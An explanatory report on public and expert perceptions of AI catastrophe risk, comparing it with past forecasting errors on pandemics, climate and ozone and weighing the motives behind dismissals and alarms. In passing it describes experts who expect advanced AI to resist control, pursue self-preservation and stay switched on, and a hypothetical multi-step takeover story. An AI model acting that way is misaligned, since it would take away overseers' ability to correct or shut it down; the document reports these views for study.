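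*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) surveyed 1,100 people about AI that humans can no longer control. On a scale from −100% to 100%, their average ratings were 18.1% for how likely this was within ten years, slightly towards the "likely" end, and 57.2% for how risky it would be. But losing control of AI wouldn't necessarily cause a catastrophe. The best evidence on when severe harm might happen is still the forecast by LEAP's experts and superforecasters. They estimated that if a major harm event happens by 2050, it is equally likely to happen before or after 2035.

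Some experts see distance as a reason not to worry about AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Of these, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, "is too far away to be worth worrying about". On a five-point scale, where 5 meant strong agreement, academics averaged 3.18 and AI safety researchers 1.86. People who agreed with the statement also tended to hold other sceptical views.

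The statement that advanced AI is too distant to worry about combines a view about timing with a view about what deserves worry, so part of the link between the two is built into the question. While 42% of respondents agreed with that statement, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These figures add up to 119%, so at least 19% of respondents must have considered advanced AI too distant to worry about and still thought researchers should be concerned.

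Field's respondents may also have had technical reasons for expecting a long wait, since only 27% thought that existing machine learning methods could produce artificial general intelligence. Those reasons may have been wrong, but they are more than a feeling of distance. The survey is also weak evidence about experts in general, because only 10% of those invited took part and only about ten were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. It predates nearly two years of rapid progress, so many respondents might answer differently now.

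### Making a policy risk feel closer

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou et al., 2026) reports two experiments on whether AI could make a policy risk feel closer. The AI system asked participants about their lives, wrote the beginning of a personal story and suggested sentences as they continued it. In the first experiment (1,007 participants), the story was about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the second (894 participants), it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted the participant's daily life. Other participants read an expert-written story on the same general topic or used the system to write about something unrelated.

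| Effect of writing a personal story, compared with reading the expert's | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | 0.36 standard deviations | 0.38 standard deviations |
| Support for the policy | 0.16 standard deviations | 0.54 standard deviations |

An increase of 0.36 standard deviations means that the average person who wrote a story felt closer to the risk than roughly 64% of those who read one. The effect on felt closeness was almost the same in both experiments, but the effect on policy attitudes was more than three times as large for satellites as for science funding. For science funding, writing a personal story did not significantly increase support compared with writing about something unrelated. People who already knew more about science funding hardly changed their views.

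Ashkinaze and colleagues expected a bigger effect for satellites because the topic is less politically divisive. But they also measured attitudes with different questions in the second experiment, which might account for some of the difference. In the science experiment, the expert's story was about a girl whose cancer had been cured, so the two groups thought about quite different consequences of funding.

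Neither risk was an AI catastrophe, and neither main outcome was an estimate of how likely the event was. People can also imagine a delayed appointment in their own lives much more easily than human extinction. The experiments do show that a risk can feel closer without people changing their minds much about what to do.

### Whether extinction warnings fail to mobilise people

Some campaigners think extinction is too remote from people's lives for warnings about it to work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about extinction had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children had the most.

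The paper has four authors, who all work for organisations involved in advocacy and communication. Much of its evidence comes from polling by the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work. Their work gives them experience of how audiences respond to messages, but also an interest in concluding that campaigns need better ones. Their test is useful evidence about which messages appeal to people, but it doesn't show that the three psychological barriers caused the result. People might have thought that extinction was unlikely or that they could do nothing about it.

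The evidence for the barriers is mixed. A large multi-laboratory project failed to reproduce the finding that reminders of death make people defend their worldview, which is central to terror management theory, the basis for the first barrier. Exponential growth bias is well established, but Lammers and colleagues reduced it with a few sentences of instruction. The research on relating things to oneself is mainly about memory. People remember information better when they connect it to their own lives, but that doesn't mean they can't care about anything else.

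Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, raised concern about an existential danger. They point out that people at the time had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. But many viewers in 1983 had been born after the war, so a danger doesn't have to resemble someone's own experience to worry them.

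The paper also suggests that much of the public may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with warnings of extinction, unlike people who work on AI safety. This explanation of people's indifference leaves out the possibility that they have considered the arguments and found them weak. A sceptic could just as easily say that safety researchers are unusually attracted to stories about the end of the world.

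Some later evidence suggests that extinction warnings can persuade people. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard. The attendees' median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and nobody raised them. But the attendees had chosen to come and were already very worried, and the study measured their opinions, not whether they acted on them. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction.

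The huge audience for Coxon's resignation post and the rise in liberals' concern since 2023 make it harder to argue that most people can't engage with the subject of AI catastrophe. Neither shows that the warnings led to political action, which is what Trippenbach and colleagues mean by mobilisation.

### Telling a feeling of distance from a belief about timing

A person may have evidence that dangerous AI is far off, and that belief should affect some of their risk estimates. Suppose Maya thinks that AI capable of causing a catastrophe will arrive in 2060 and will then have a 10% chance of causing one by 2100. Her estimate should be close to zero for 2050 but 10% for 2100. If she gives almost zero for both dates only because the technology is decades away, she is letting distance lower her 2100 estimate more than her own timeline justifies. She might have another reason for the low estimate,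 such as expecting people to solve the safety problems first. Some of the disagreement about AI risk is about timing, since the concerned and sceptical groups in the adversarial collaboration gave much closer estimates for a thousand-year period than for the period to 2100.

Whether the problem deserves attention today also depends on how long effective safeguards would take to develop, not only on when Maya expects the danger. If they would take thirty years, work on a danger expected in 2060 would need to begin almost immediately, but if they would take two, it might be sensible to wait and learn more about the technology.

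Vividness can instead lead people to overestimate a risk. Under the availability heuristic, people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using this to raise concern, by telling vivid stories of present-day harm "regardless of how common they may be". Such stories might win support for good policies, but someone who hears many of them could think the harms are more common than they are.

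Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, found a possible example of vividness affecting judgments of likelihood. They described two futures to American parents, one with strong action on climate change and one with little. Some parents read a factual report, while others read AI-generated letters from a person living in 2050, in some cases presented as their own child. The letters increased empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on donations or support for climate policy. Parents who read the letters also thought the good future less likely than those who read the report did, although both described the same two scenarios.

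That last result came from an exploratory analysis. The main sample of 1,654 also included only people who had read about both futures, and more of them were in the report group (659) than in either letter group (515 and 480), so the people who finished the letters may have differed from those who finished the report.

A detailed story of an AI takeover may show readers a route to catastrophe that they hadn't considered, but the extra details make that particular story less likely. If it has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of the whole sequence is only 33% (0.8⁵). A sceptic would be wrong to treat that figure as the total risk of catastrophe, because there may be many other routes to it.

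## Expert errors about pandemics and climate change

Most of the people in these experiments were not experts on the risks they judged. Specialists in infectious disease and climate have made public forecasts about dangers to millions of people, and some of those forecasts can now be compared with what happened. Specialists have both overstated and understated the dangers. Motivated reasoning could explain a bad forecast, but so could missing evidence or a deliberate decision to be cautious.

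### The swine flu programme of 1976

In early 1976, during an outbreak of respiratory illness at Fort Dix, New Jersey, a sick army recruit went on an overnight hike and died. Tests showed that he and three others had swine flu. At the time, experts believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the new virus, but health officials found no sign of it spreading between people anywhere else.

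Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, used interviews and official files to reconstruct what happened next. On 10 March, an advisory committee to the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) discussed the virus. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they didn't tell each other their figures. Three days later, the CDC's director, David Sencer, finished a memo that described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. On 15 March, the health secretary, David Mathews, asked how probable it was and was told "unknown". He then wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year.

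Nobody had found new evidence in those five days. Mathews had also merged two separate questions, because a virus can spread widely and still be mild:

chance of a severe pandemic = chance that the virus spreads × chance that it is severe if it spreads

If both chances were 2%, the probability of a severe pandemic was 0.04%, or one in 2,500. If both were 20%, it was 4%.

President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million. Between 1 October and 16 December, more than 40 million people received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. The pandemic never came. Officials suspended the programme when doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal paralysis, in vaccinated people. Vaccinated people had about a one in 105,000 risk of the syndrome, eleven times the risk for unvaccinated people, and a one in two million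 risk of death. Among 40 million people, those rates imply about 380 cases and 20 deaths.

Some of the advisers had motives for alarm. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu specialist, wanted to show the country the value of preventive medicine. Another committee member told Neustadt and Fineberg that he had seen a chance to "strike a blow for epidemiology". But CDC staff expected people to be angry about vaccine shortages if a pandemic came, and to accuse the agency of raising a false alarm if it didn't. Neustadt and Fineberg also reject the popular theory that Ford was playing party politics.

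They put more weight on overconfidence in theories based on very little evidence. Kilbourne had written that pandemics came every eleven years, a pattern he inferred from the two intervals between outbreaks in 1946, 1957 and 1968.

There was a reasonable case for caution even at low odds. A one in 2,500 chance of a million deaths amounts to 400 expected deaths, twenty times the vaccine's apparent toll. The million was an extreme figure, and a vaccine wouldn't have saved everyone, but the risk still justified making the vaccine. Injecting it straight away was a separate decision. Russell Alexander, a committee member, asked what evidence would make officials stockpile the vaccine instead of using it. According to a reporter who was there, nobody answered. Sencer's staff had already rejected stockpiling because the vaccine took two weeks to work, and air travellers could spread flu across the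 country in that time. That was a serious objection in March. By October, the virus had caused no outbreak anywhere for about eight months, and the officials had never agreed on how long an absence would change their minds.

### The dispute over the 2009 pandemic

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of a new H1N1 flu virus on 11 June 2009. The virus killed fewer people than many experts had feared. *Mortality Burden of the 2009 A/H1N1 Influenza Pandemic in France* estimated that the death rate in France was 2.8 times lower than in ordinary flu seasons. In *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO of having "vastly overestimated" the danger, and complained of wasted public money and unjustified fear.

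The Assembly also raised the possibility that drug companies had influenced the decisions. Cohen and Carter (2010), in *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"*, reported that scientists who helped WHO plan for a pandemic had done paid work for companies that stood to gain from WHO's guidance. An editorial in the same journal, *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, cited an expert who wrote WHO's advice on antiviral drugs while being paid by Roche, the maker of Tamiflu. WHO had also kept the names of its emergency committee members secret.

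WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, wrote that commercial interests had not entered her decisions about the flu pandemic "for one second" (Mara, 2010, *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*). Butler, in *Flu experts rebut conflict claims*, called the suspicions of commercial influence unsubstantiated.

An outside committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the account of the 1976 programme, reviewed the whole response in WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011). The committee questioned staff, advisers and drug companies, read internal documents, and found no evidence of commercial influence. It also found that WHO had waited to declare a pandemic until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions. That delay is hard to explain if, as critics suspected, WHO rushed the declaration to trigger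 vaccine contracts and enrich manufacturers.

The committee did criticise how WHO handled conflicts of interest. Five members of the emergency committee and one adviser had declared possible conflicts, which WHO didn't publish until the pandemic was over. Some of these conflicts were small. WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee* shows that the adviser, Neil Ferguson, had earned less than $7,000 from drug companies in 2007 and then stopped consulting for them. The ties are weak evidence that WHO exaggerated the danger if many leading flu specialists have them, because investigators would then find some among WHO's advisers either way.

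Missing evidence explains more of the error. Among 899 patients in Mexican hospitals in the spring of 2009, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. Early figures like these can make a virus look deadlier than it is, because people with mild cases don't go to hospital. Officials had also spent years preparing for H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections. Two Canadian doctors quoted by Inside Story blamed WHO's "rigid adherence" to its existing plans rather than blaming drug companies. In August 2009, a panel advising the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The middle of that range was about five times the later estimate of American deaths.

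The review committee added that public health officials believe in erring on the side of safety, and that critics should judge WHO only by what it knew at the time. This is a good defence of the June 2009 declaration, but it doesn't answer the Assembly's other complaint, that WHO was still unwilling to revise its assessment a year later. Refusing to revise an assessment after good news would be better evidence of bias than an early overestimate.

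Calling the 2009 pandemic mild can also mislead. In the United States, 87% of those who died were under 65, and working-age adults were twelve times as likely to die as in a typical flu season. *The association between socioeconomic status and pandemic influenza* lists an estimate of 123,000 to 203,000 deaths worldwide in the last nine months of 2009. According to *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project*, the pandemic killed about ten times as many people as laboratories had confirmed.

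### Reassurance about COVID-19

In early 2020, many officials told people to worry more about flu than about the new coronavirus. On 1 February, the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, tweeted, in rhyme, that the risk was low for coronavirus but high for flu. On 28 February, Anthony Fauci and two colleagues wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that COVID-19 might turn out more like a severe flu season, or the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968, than like the much deadlier SARS.

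Adams was describing the risk that day, when the United States had only a handful of confirmed cases. That says little about a virus to which almost nobody is immune, especially if people underestimate exponential growth. Fauci and colleagues had a better argument. The reported death rate in China left out many mild cases, so they thought the true rate might be well below 1%. A later estimate for the world was about 0.46%. But they put the rate for seasonal flu at 0.1%, and the death toll also depends on how many people catch the disease:

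deaths = number of people infected × share of infected people who die

Some of the reassurance was insincere. On 7 February, President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus was deadlier than "even your strenuous flus". A month later he publicly compared it to ordinary flu, and on 19 March he told Woodward that he liked playing it down because he didn't want to create a panic. Since Trump had privately recognised the danger, his public statements are poor evidence of motivated reasoning. Officials may have good reason to speak calmly, but telling people that a risk is low gives them less reason to prepare for it.

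*Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a British survey from March 2020, found that healthcare workers and the public both underestimated the pandemic's size and duration. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople for forecasts to the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The experts included statisticians, modellers, doctors and epidemiologists. For each question, participants gave a best guess and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. If they were well calibrated, about 25% of the ranges should have missed the answer.

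| Question | Outcome | Experts' median | Laypeople's median | Experts whose range missed | Laypeople whose range missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 64% | 90% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 60% | 92% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 43% | 80% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 58% | 90% |

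Experts did better than laypeople on every question, but their ranges were still far too narrow. Being good with numbers didn't make up for a lack of expertise. Among the most numerate quarter of laypeople, between 73% and 90% of ranges missed the correct answer, depending on the question.

The laypeople thought the disease was more than three times as deadly as it was, and predicted about one twenty-fifth as many infections as occurred. Neither denial nor panic fits both errors, and it is hard to think of a wish that would cause them. They may have relied on official case counts, which at the time mostly covered people ill enough to be tested and so made infections look rarer and deadlier than they were. The experts had probably seen better estimates of the death rate.

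The study has some weaknesses. The experts volunteered through social media, and people who give a best guess first tend to choose a narrower range around it. The infection and death-rate figures in the outcome column are estimates. The year's death toll also depended on decisions the government hadn't yet made.

Epidemic modellers could be overconfident too. Recchia and colleagues describe a survey of 18 American modellers in mid-March 2020. About 15 of them gave a range for US cases reported by 29 March that fell entirely below the actual number. Their combined range for American deaths that year, 195,000 to 1.2 million, did include the actual figure of about 380,000.

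Forecasts during the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa tended to be too high. Only 37% of published predictions came within 50% of the actual number of deaths, and four of seven "best-case" scenarios predicted more deaths than occurred. Experts were overconfident in both outbreaks but erred in opposite directions.

### Whether climate scientists avoid drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that scientists tend to understate climate change, a bias they call "erring on the side of least drama". People who doubt that climate change is serious often accuse scientists of the opposite, exaggerating it to win attention and funding. Scientists value restraint and objectivity, and an alarming result can make them look emotional to their colleagues. Brysse and colleagues think scientists therefore demand stronger evidence for dramatic conclusions than for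 mild ones. If so, this is motivated reasoning, with the directional goal of not looking like an alarmist.

Their main evidence comes from comparing measurements with projections by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In 2001, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. In 2007, Arctic summer sea ice shrank much faster than any of the IPCC's models had simulated. Temperatures rose about as much as projected.

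Other projections were too high. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected more warming and sea level rise than occurred. Its statements about hurricanes were also slightly stronger than those of a later expert group. The reviews that Brysse and colleagues cite cover only a few aspects of the climate, and some use much of the same data, so they aren't independent confirmations of a general bias.

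The IPCC's 2007 report shows how hard it is to identify the cause of a low estimate. It projected that sea level would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, but left out the possibility that ice would flow faster from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea. The available models couldn't predict that flow reliably, and the IPCC explained the omission. Soon afterwards, some scientists gave estimates as high as two metres. Brysse and colleagues point out that the IPCC chose a less alarming option than the alternatives. Several of the report's authors told them it was the best judgment possible with the information they had.

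A 2019 post on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, questioned the "least drama" thesis, arguing that the examples, including the ice sheets, show a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. If scientists leave out effects they can't calculate, and those effects would make the outlook worse, their estimates will be too low even if they don't mind sounding dramatic. Researchers could test the two explanations by looking at cases where the omitted effects would have improved the outlook. Scientists who simply prefer numbers would leave those out too, and their estimates would be too high.

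Scientists may also publish milder estimates than they believe. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and colleagues that for many scenarios, climate scientists' best guesses were worse than those in the IPCC's report. If Shanklin is right, some of the scientists' restraint is in what they publish rather than in how they weigh the evidence.

### When a warning does not come true

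In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. They had measured very high levels of chlorine monoxide, which helps destroy ozone. But the reactions also need cloud particles that form only in extreme cold, and the late winter turned out warm. No hole appeared, and newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman responded by promising not to issue another press release until the agency had "a complete story to tell", which could delay a warning until it was too late to use. The scientists had been right about the chemistry, but their warning depended on weather that nobody could predict. An Arctic hole did form after the unusually long cold of the 2010–11 winter.

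Successful prevention can also make a correct warning look wrong. Suppose an epidemiologist says that an outbreak has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people if the government does nothing, and a 5% chance if it acts quickly. The government acts quickly, and few people die. This outcome fits the 5% forecast but can't test the 50% one, which assumed that the government would do nothing. In September 2014, the CDC projected up to 1.4 million Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by the following January if nothing changed. West Africa eventually reported fewer than 30,000. But governments, aid workers and local people had changed what they were doing, so the difference between those numbers doesn't measure the projection's error.

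People can also excuse any failed warning by claiming that prevention worked. The best check is to look at places that took no precautions. Vaccination can't explain why the swine flu pandemic feared in 1976 never came, because the disease had disappeared months before anyone received the vaccine, and it didn't cause an epidemic in any country.

This check would be hard to apply to an AI catastrophe. If developers everywhere adopted strong safeguards and the century passed safely, researchers would have no world without safeguards to compare it with. They can compare protected and unprotected AI systems for smaller harms, such as help with cyberattacks, but the results would provide only limited evidence about loss of control.

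### What applies to AI

Pandemic forecasters can study many earlier outbreaks and often find out within weeks whether they were right. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed disease modellers 13 times between February and May 2020. Researchers can also use such quick results to learn which methods work. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes three earlier studies in which people tended to beat mathematical models at predicting cases of flu-like illness or COVID-19. In the two COVID-19 studies, the models' combined forecasts of deaths were more accurate than people's.

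Climate scientists wait longer for results, but they understand the basic physical mechanism and have measured in laboratories how much heat radiation carbon dioxide absorbs. When sea level projections turned out too low, scientists could trace part of the error to melting ice. Nobody has an equation that gives the probability of losing control of an AI system with a certain level of ability, and there has been no AI catastrophe to check one against.

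The history of these errors therefore can't show whether current estimates of AI risk are too high or too low. Someone alarmed about AI can cite COVID-19 and sea level, while someone who dismisses the danger can cite the flu scares of 1976 and 2009. These cases are famous largely because the forecasts were wrong, so they can't even show how often disease experts err in each direction. Measuring that would require also counting the warnings and reassurances that proved correct, which few people remember.

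The evidence of overconfidence is more useful. If disease experts gave ranges that were far too narrow even when they had data on the outbreak, AI experts have good reason to doubt their own precision. This applies equally to those who are sure the risk is below 0.1% and those who are sure it is above 50%. Media visibility could make the problem worse. Recchia and colleagues cite research by Tetlock, who found that the political experts journalists consulted most often also tended to be the most overconfident.

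The events of 1976 also show how an estimate can change as people pass it on. Within a week, the committee's private odds of 2% to 20% had turned into a prediction of a million deaths. Others repeated Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" as a 25% chance of extinction. Writing down the number and exactly what it refers to would make such changes easier to catch. Alexander's unanswered question applies equally to AI. A government that restricts AI and a company that releases a more powerful model could both say beforehand what evidence would make them stop.

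## Motives behind dismissals and alarms about AI, and what they prove

After the 2009 flu pandemic, an outside committee could question WHO's staff and read its internal documents to look for commercial influence. People who argue about AI rarely have such evidence. They usually infer each other's motives from jobs, friendships and public statements, and both sides have found many reasons for suspicion. A few people have also described such motives in themselves.

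### Motives for dismissal

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tries to explain why he had paid so little attention to such risks during a career that began in 1986. He recalls reading a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book about the danger of losing control of AI more capable than people. He understood the argument but didn't take in what it meant for his own career. He continued to feel good about his research, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe.

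Pride in his work was part of the reason. Bengio had built his identity around doing something useful for society, and he writes that it is painful to think one may have contributed to something terribly destructive. He thinks people in that position tend to push the thought away or look for reassuring arguments.

He also had technical reasons. He believed that human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory performed too poorly to seem threatening. When ChatGPT came out, he immediately looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two its command of language had impressed him, and GPT-4 then showed progress in reasoning, which he had expected to be much harder. He came to think, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

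It is hard to tell from this account how much the motive mattered. Bengio changed his mind when new evidence arrived, as someone with honest reasons would. He looked for ChatGPT's failures, which might mean that he held unwelcome evidence to a higher standard, but a good scientist would also test a new system that way. His response to Russell's book seems more revealing, because he accepted the argument and carried on as before. Yet someone who thinks a danger is a century away can accept that it is real and still reasonably work on something else. Bengio also gave this account after he had become alarmed, when he had reason to look for a fault in his old view.

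Other people find the subject too upsetting to think about. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and Igor Ivanov is a psychotherapist whose clients include people working on AI safety. In a published conversation, they argue that this discomfort leads many people to deny the risk. Ivanov's mother told him that she wanted to believe he was wrong. Meindertsma often hears people say that they don't want to look into the subject because it sounds so bad. Some of these people may be avoiding the subject without concluding that the danger is small.

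Meindertsma also notices that people who dismiss the danger give very different reasons. Some think powerful AI is far off, some think it will be safe by default, and others trust developers not to build it until they can make it safe. He considers denial a common way of coping with bad news. But different people can honestly doubt an argument at different points, and people alarmed about AI also disagree about how a catastrophe would happen. It would be more suspicious if one person gave a new reason every time somebody answered the last one.

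Critics also suspect that money and fear of regulation motivate reassuring statements about AI. Marc Andreessen is an obvious target because his venture capital firm invests in AI companies. He said he wrote his long June 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). Mark Zuckerberg seems to have had a similar worry earlier. According to *Genius Makers*, by the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg met Elon Musk in 2014 hoping to get him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want politicians to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. Fear of regulation can explain why an executive speaks up or wants others to be quiet, but it doesn't show what the executive believes about the danger.

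Hope can have a similar effect. Andreessen expects AI to improve almost everything people care about and calls developing it a moral obligation. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases has a reason to resist any argument for stopping its development. But many people who are alarmed about AI have the same hopes. Bengio had worked on using AI to discover drugs and fight climate change, so he would have preferred his conclusion that AI was dangerous to be false.

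### Motives for alarm

Andreessen's essay, on the website of his firm a16z, also contains the best-known attack on the motives of people who warn about AI. He borrows an idea that economists use to explain Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, while bootleggers profited from it by selling alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's version, as SiliconANGLE (2023) explains, the Baptists spread a moral panic and the bootleggers take advantage of it.

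Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but in his telling the big banks took over the reform and became much larger. He thinks the same thing is happening with AI, and that fear of catastrophe will produce rules that protect a few companies from competition.

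Andreessen also alleges that some of the sincere campaigners have motives of their own, including a sense of importance. He recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann responded to Robert Oppenheimer's remorse over nuclear weapons by remarking that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. A researcher who says that their invention may destroy the world is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful. Andreessen thinks this explains why some people warn about AI while continuing to build it.

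Funding is another alleged motive. Andreessen says professional AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers". Someone whose salary comes from studying a danger does have a motive to believe the danger is serious. How strong it is depends on what other work they could do. A safety researcher who could earn just as much by making AI systems more capable wouldn't lose income by deciding the risk was small, though they might lose colleagues and a sense of purpose.

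Andreessen's third charge is about group loyalty. He calls concern about AI risk a cult and compares it to religious movements that expect a disaster to transform society. The comparison would prove little even if it were fair, because some predictions of disaster are correct, and people who warned of nuclear war also expected sudden, total destruction. Andreessen also predicts total transformation when he says AI will save the world. Less hostile critics in online forums say groupthink has inflated risk estimates within the community that worries about AI.

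Some worried people in those forums admit to loyalty and, having taken a public position, to wanting events to prove them right. Bengio describes the same pressure. He says researchers find it hard to accept they have been wrong, especially in the eyes of others. He asks everyone with a strong view to examine the emotions behind it, including himself, since he has now taken a very public stance on the other side.

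People can also enjoy working to prevent a catastrophe. Ivanov says that AI safety is "a lot of fun" because it constantly pushes him to develop. Meindertsma finds his campaigning far less fun than his ordinary job as a programmer, and says he cried often for about two months after he began to picture how AI could affect his own life. People who share an opinion and a cause can feel very differently about the work, so it is risky to guess someone's motives from the side they are on.

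### Whether companies gain from talk of extinction

The charge that attracted the most attention in September 2026 was that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful. If such talk were generally good for business, we would expect most companies that profit from AI to do it.

For years, most leading technology executives played down the danger of AI. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. That November, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, told the *New Yorker* that he had never worried about the technology. Exceptions included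 Elon Musk, who had warned about extinction for years, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

Most of the companies whose leaders have warned about extinction build the most advanced models. They might gain from these warnings because they are selling the capabilities that the warnings describe. But Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, became less alarming in public as his company grew. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his September 2024 essay about the future of AI didn't mention extinction.

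A cynic could say that Altman used fear to attract money and talent while OpenAI was small, and dropped it when it began to threaten profits. A more charitable explanation is that he became more optimistic after seeing how existing models behaved. A third is that he was as worried as ever but under more pressure from investors and lawyers. His statements fit all three explanations, so they don't show which is right.

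Companies' lobbying is a better test of the claim that they want rules to keep out competitors. In 2024 California's legislature considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have imposed binding safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. The companies' opposition is hard to reconcile with the theory that large companies spread fear to get regulation. They might still have welcomed a different law that cost them less and their smaller rivals more.

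Evan Hubinger's warning in September 2026 might have impressed investors with the power of Anthropic's models, but it might also have frightened them with the prospect of lawsuits and restrictions. Jacob Coxon's warning is harder to explain as marketing, because he had resigned from the company.

The company leaders who by October 2026 were calling for a slowdown might still benefit if it applied to everyone and preserved their lead. A company that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage, so its warnings are easier to believe. Overall, the record counts against the claim that talk of extinction generally benefits the AI industry, though a particular company or executive may sometimes have used it for publicity.

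### What studies of experts show

Comparing experts on the two sides might be a better way to find out whether motives explain their views. In the survey of 111 people with machine learning experience, Field found two clusters of opinion. People in one cluster saw AI as a tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks were overstated. People in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

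Many of the experts knew little about research on AI safety. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of respondents said they knew this idea fairly well or better, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. "Scalable oversight" means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents familiar with that term, 15% thought we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the others.

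Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be right, but familiarity with the research was only weakly related to some sceptical beliefs. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, because people who don't find the danger plausible have little reason to learn the vocabulary. And someone can grasp an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", which refers to the theory behind that prediction.

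The survey also included an experiment in which each participant read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three warned about powerful technology, while the fourth was an ordinary news story that didn't mention existential risk. People's views changed little whichever they read. Field thinks some readers may have been defensive. They may also have heard the arguments before, or wanted more than a short extract before changing their minds about a subject they worked on. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

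The survey's closest measure of what people want is a question about how soon artificial general intelligence should be built. People who wanted it soon agreed more that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, averaging 3.4 out of 5, compared with 1.8 for people who never wanted it built. The first group might be playing down the danger because they want the technology, and the second might be exaggerating it because they don't. But honest reasoning would produce the same pattern, because people who think an AI can always be turned off should be more willing to build it.

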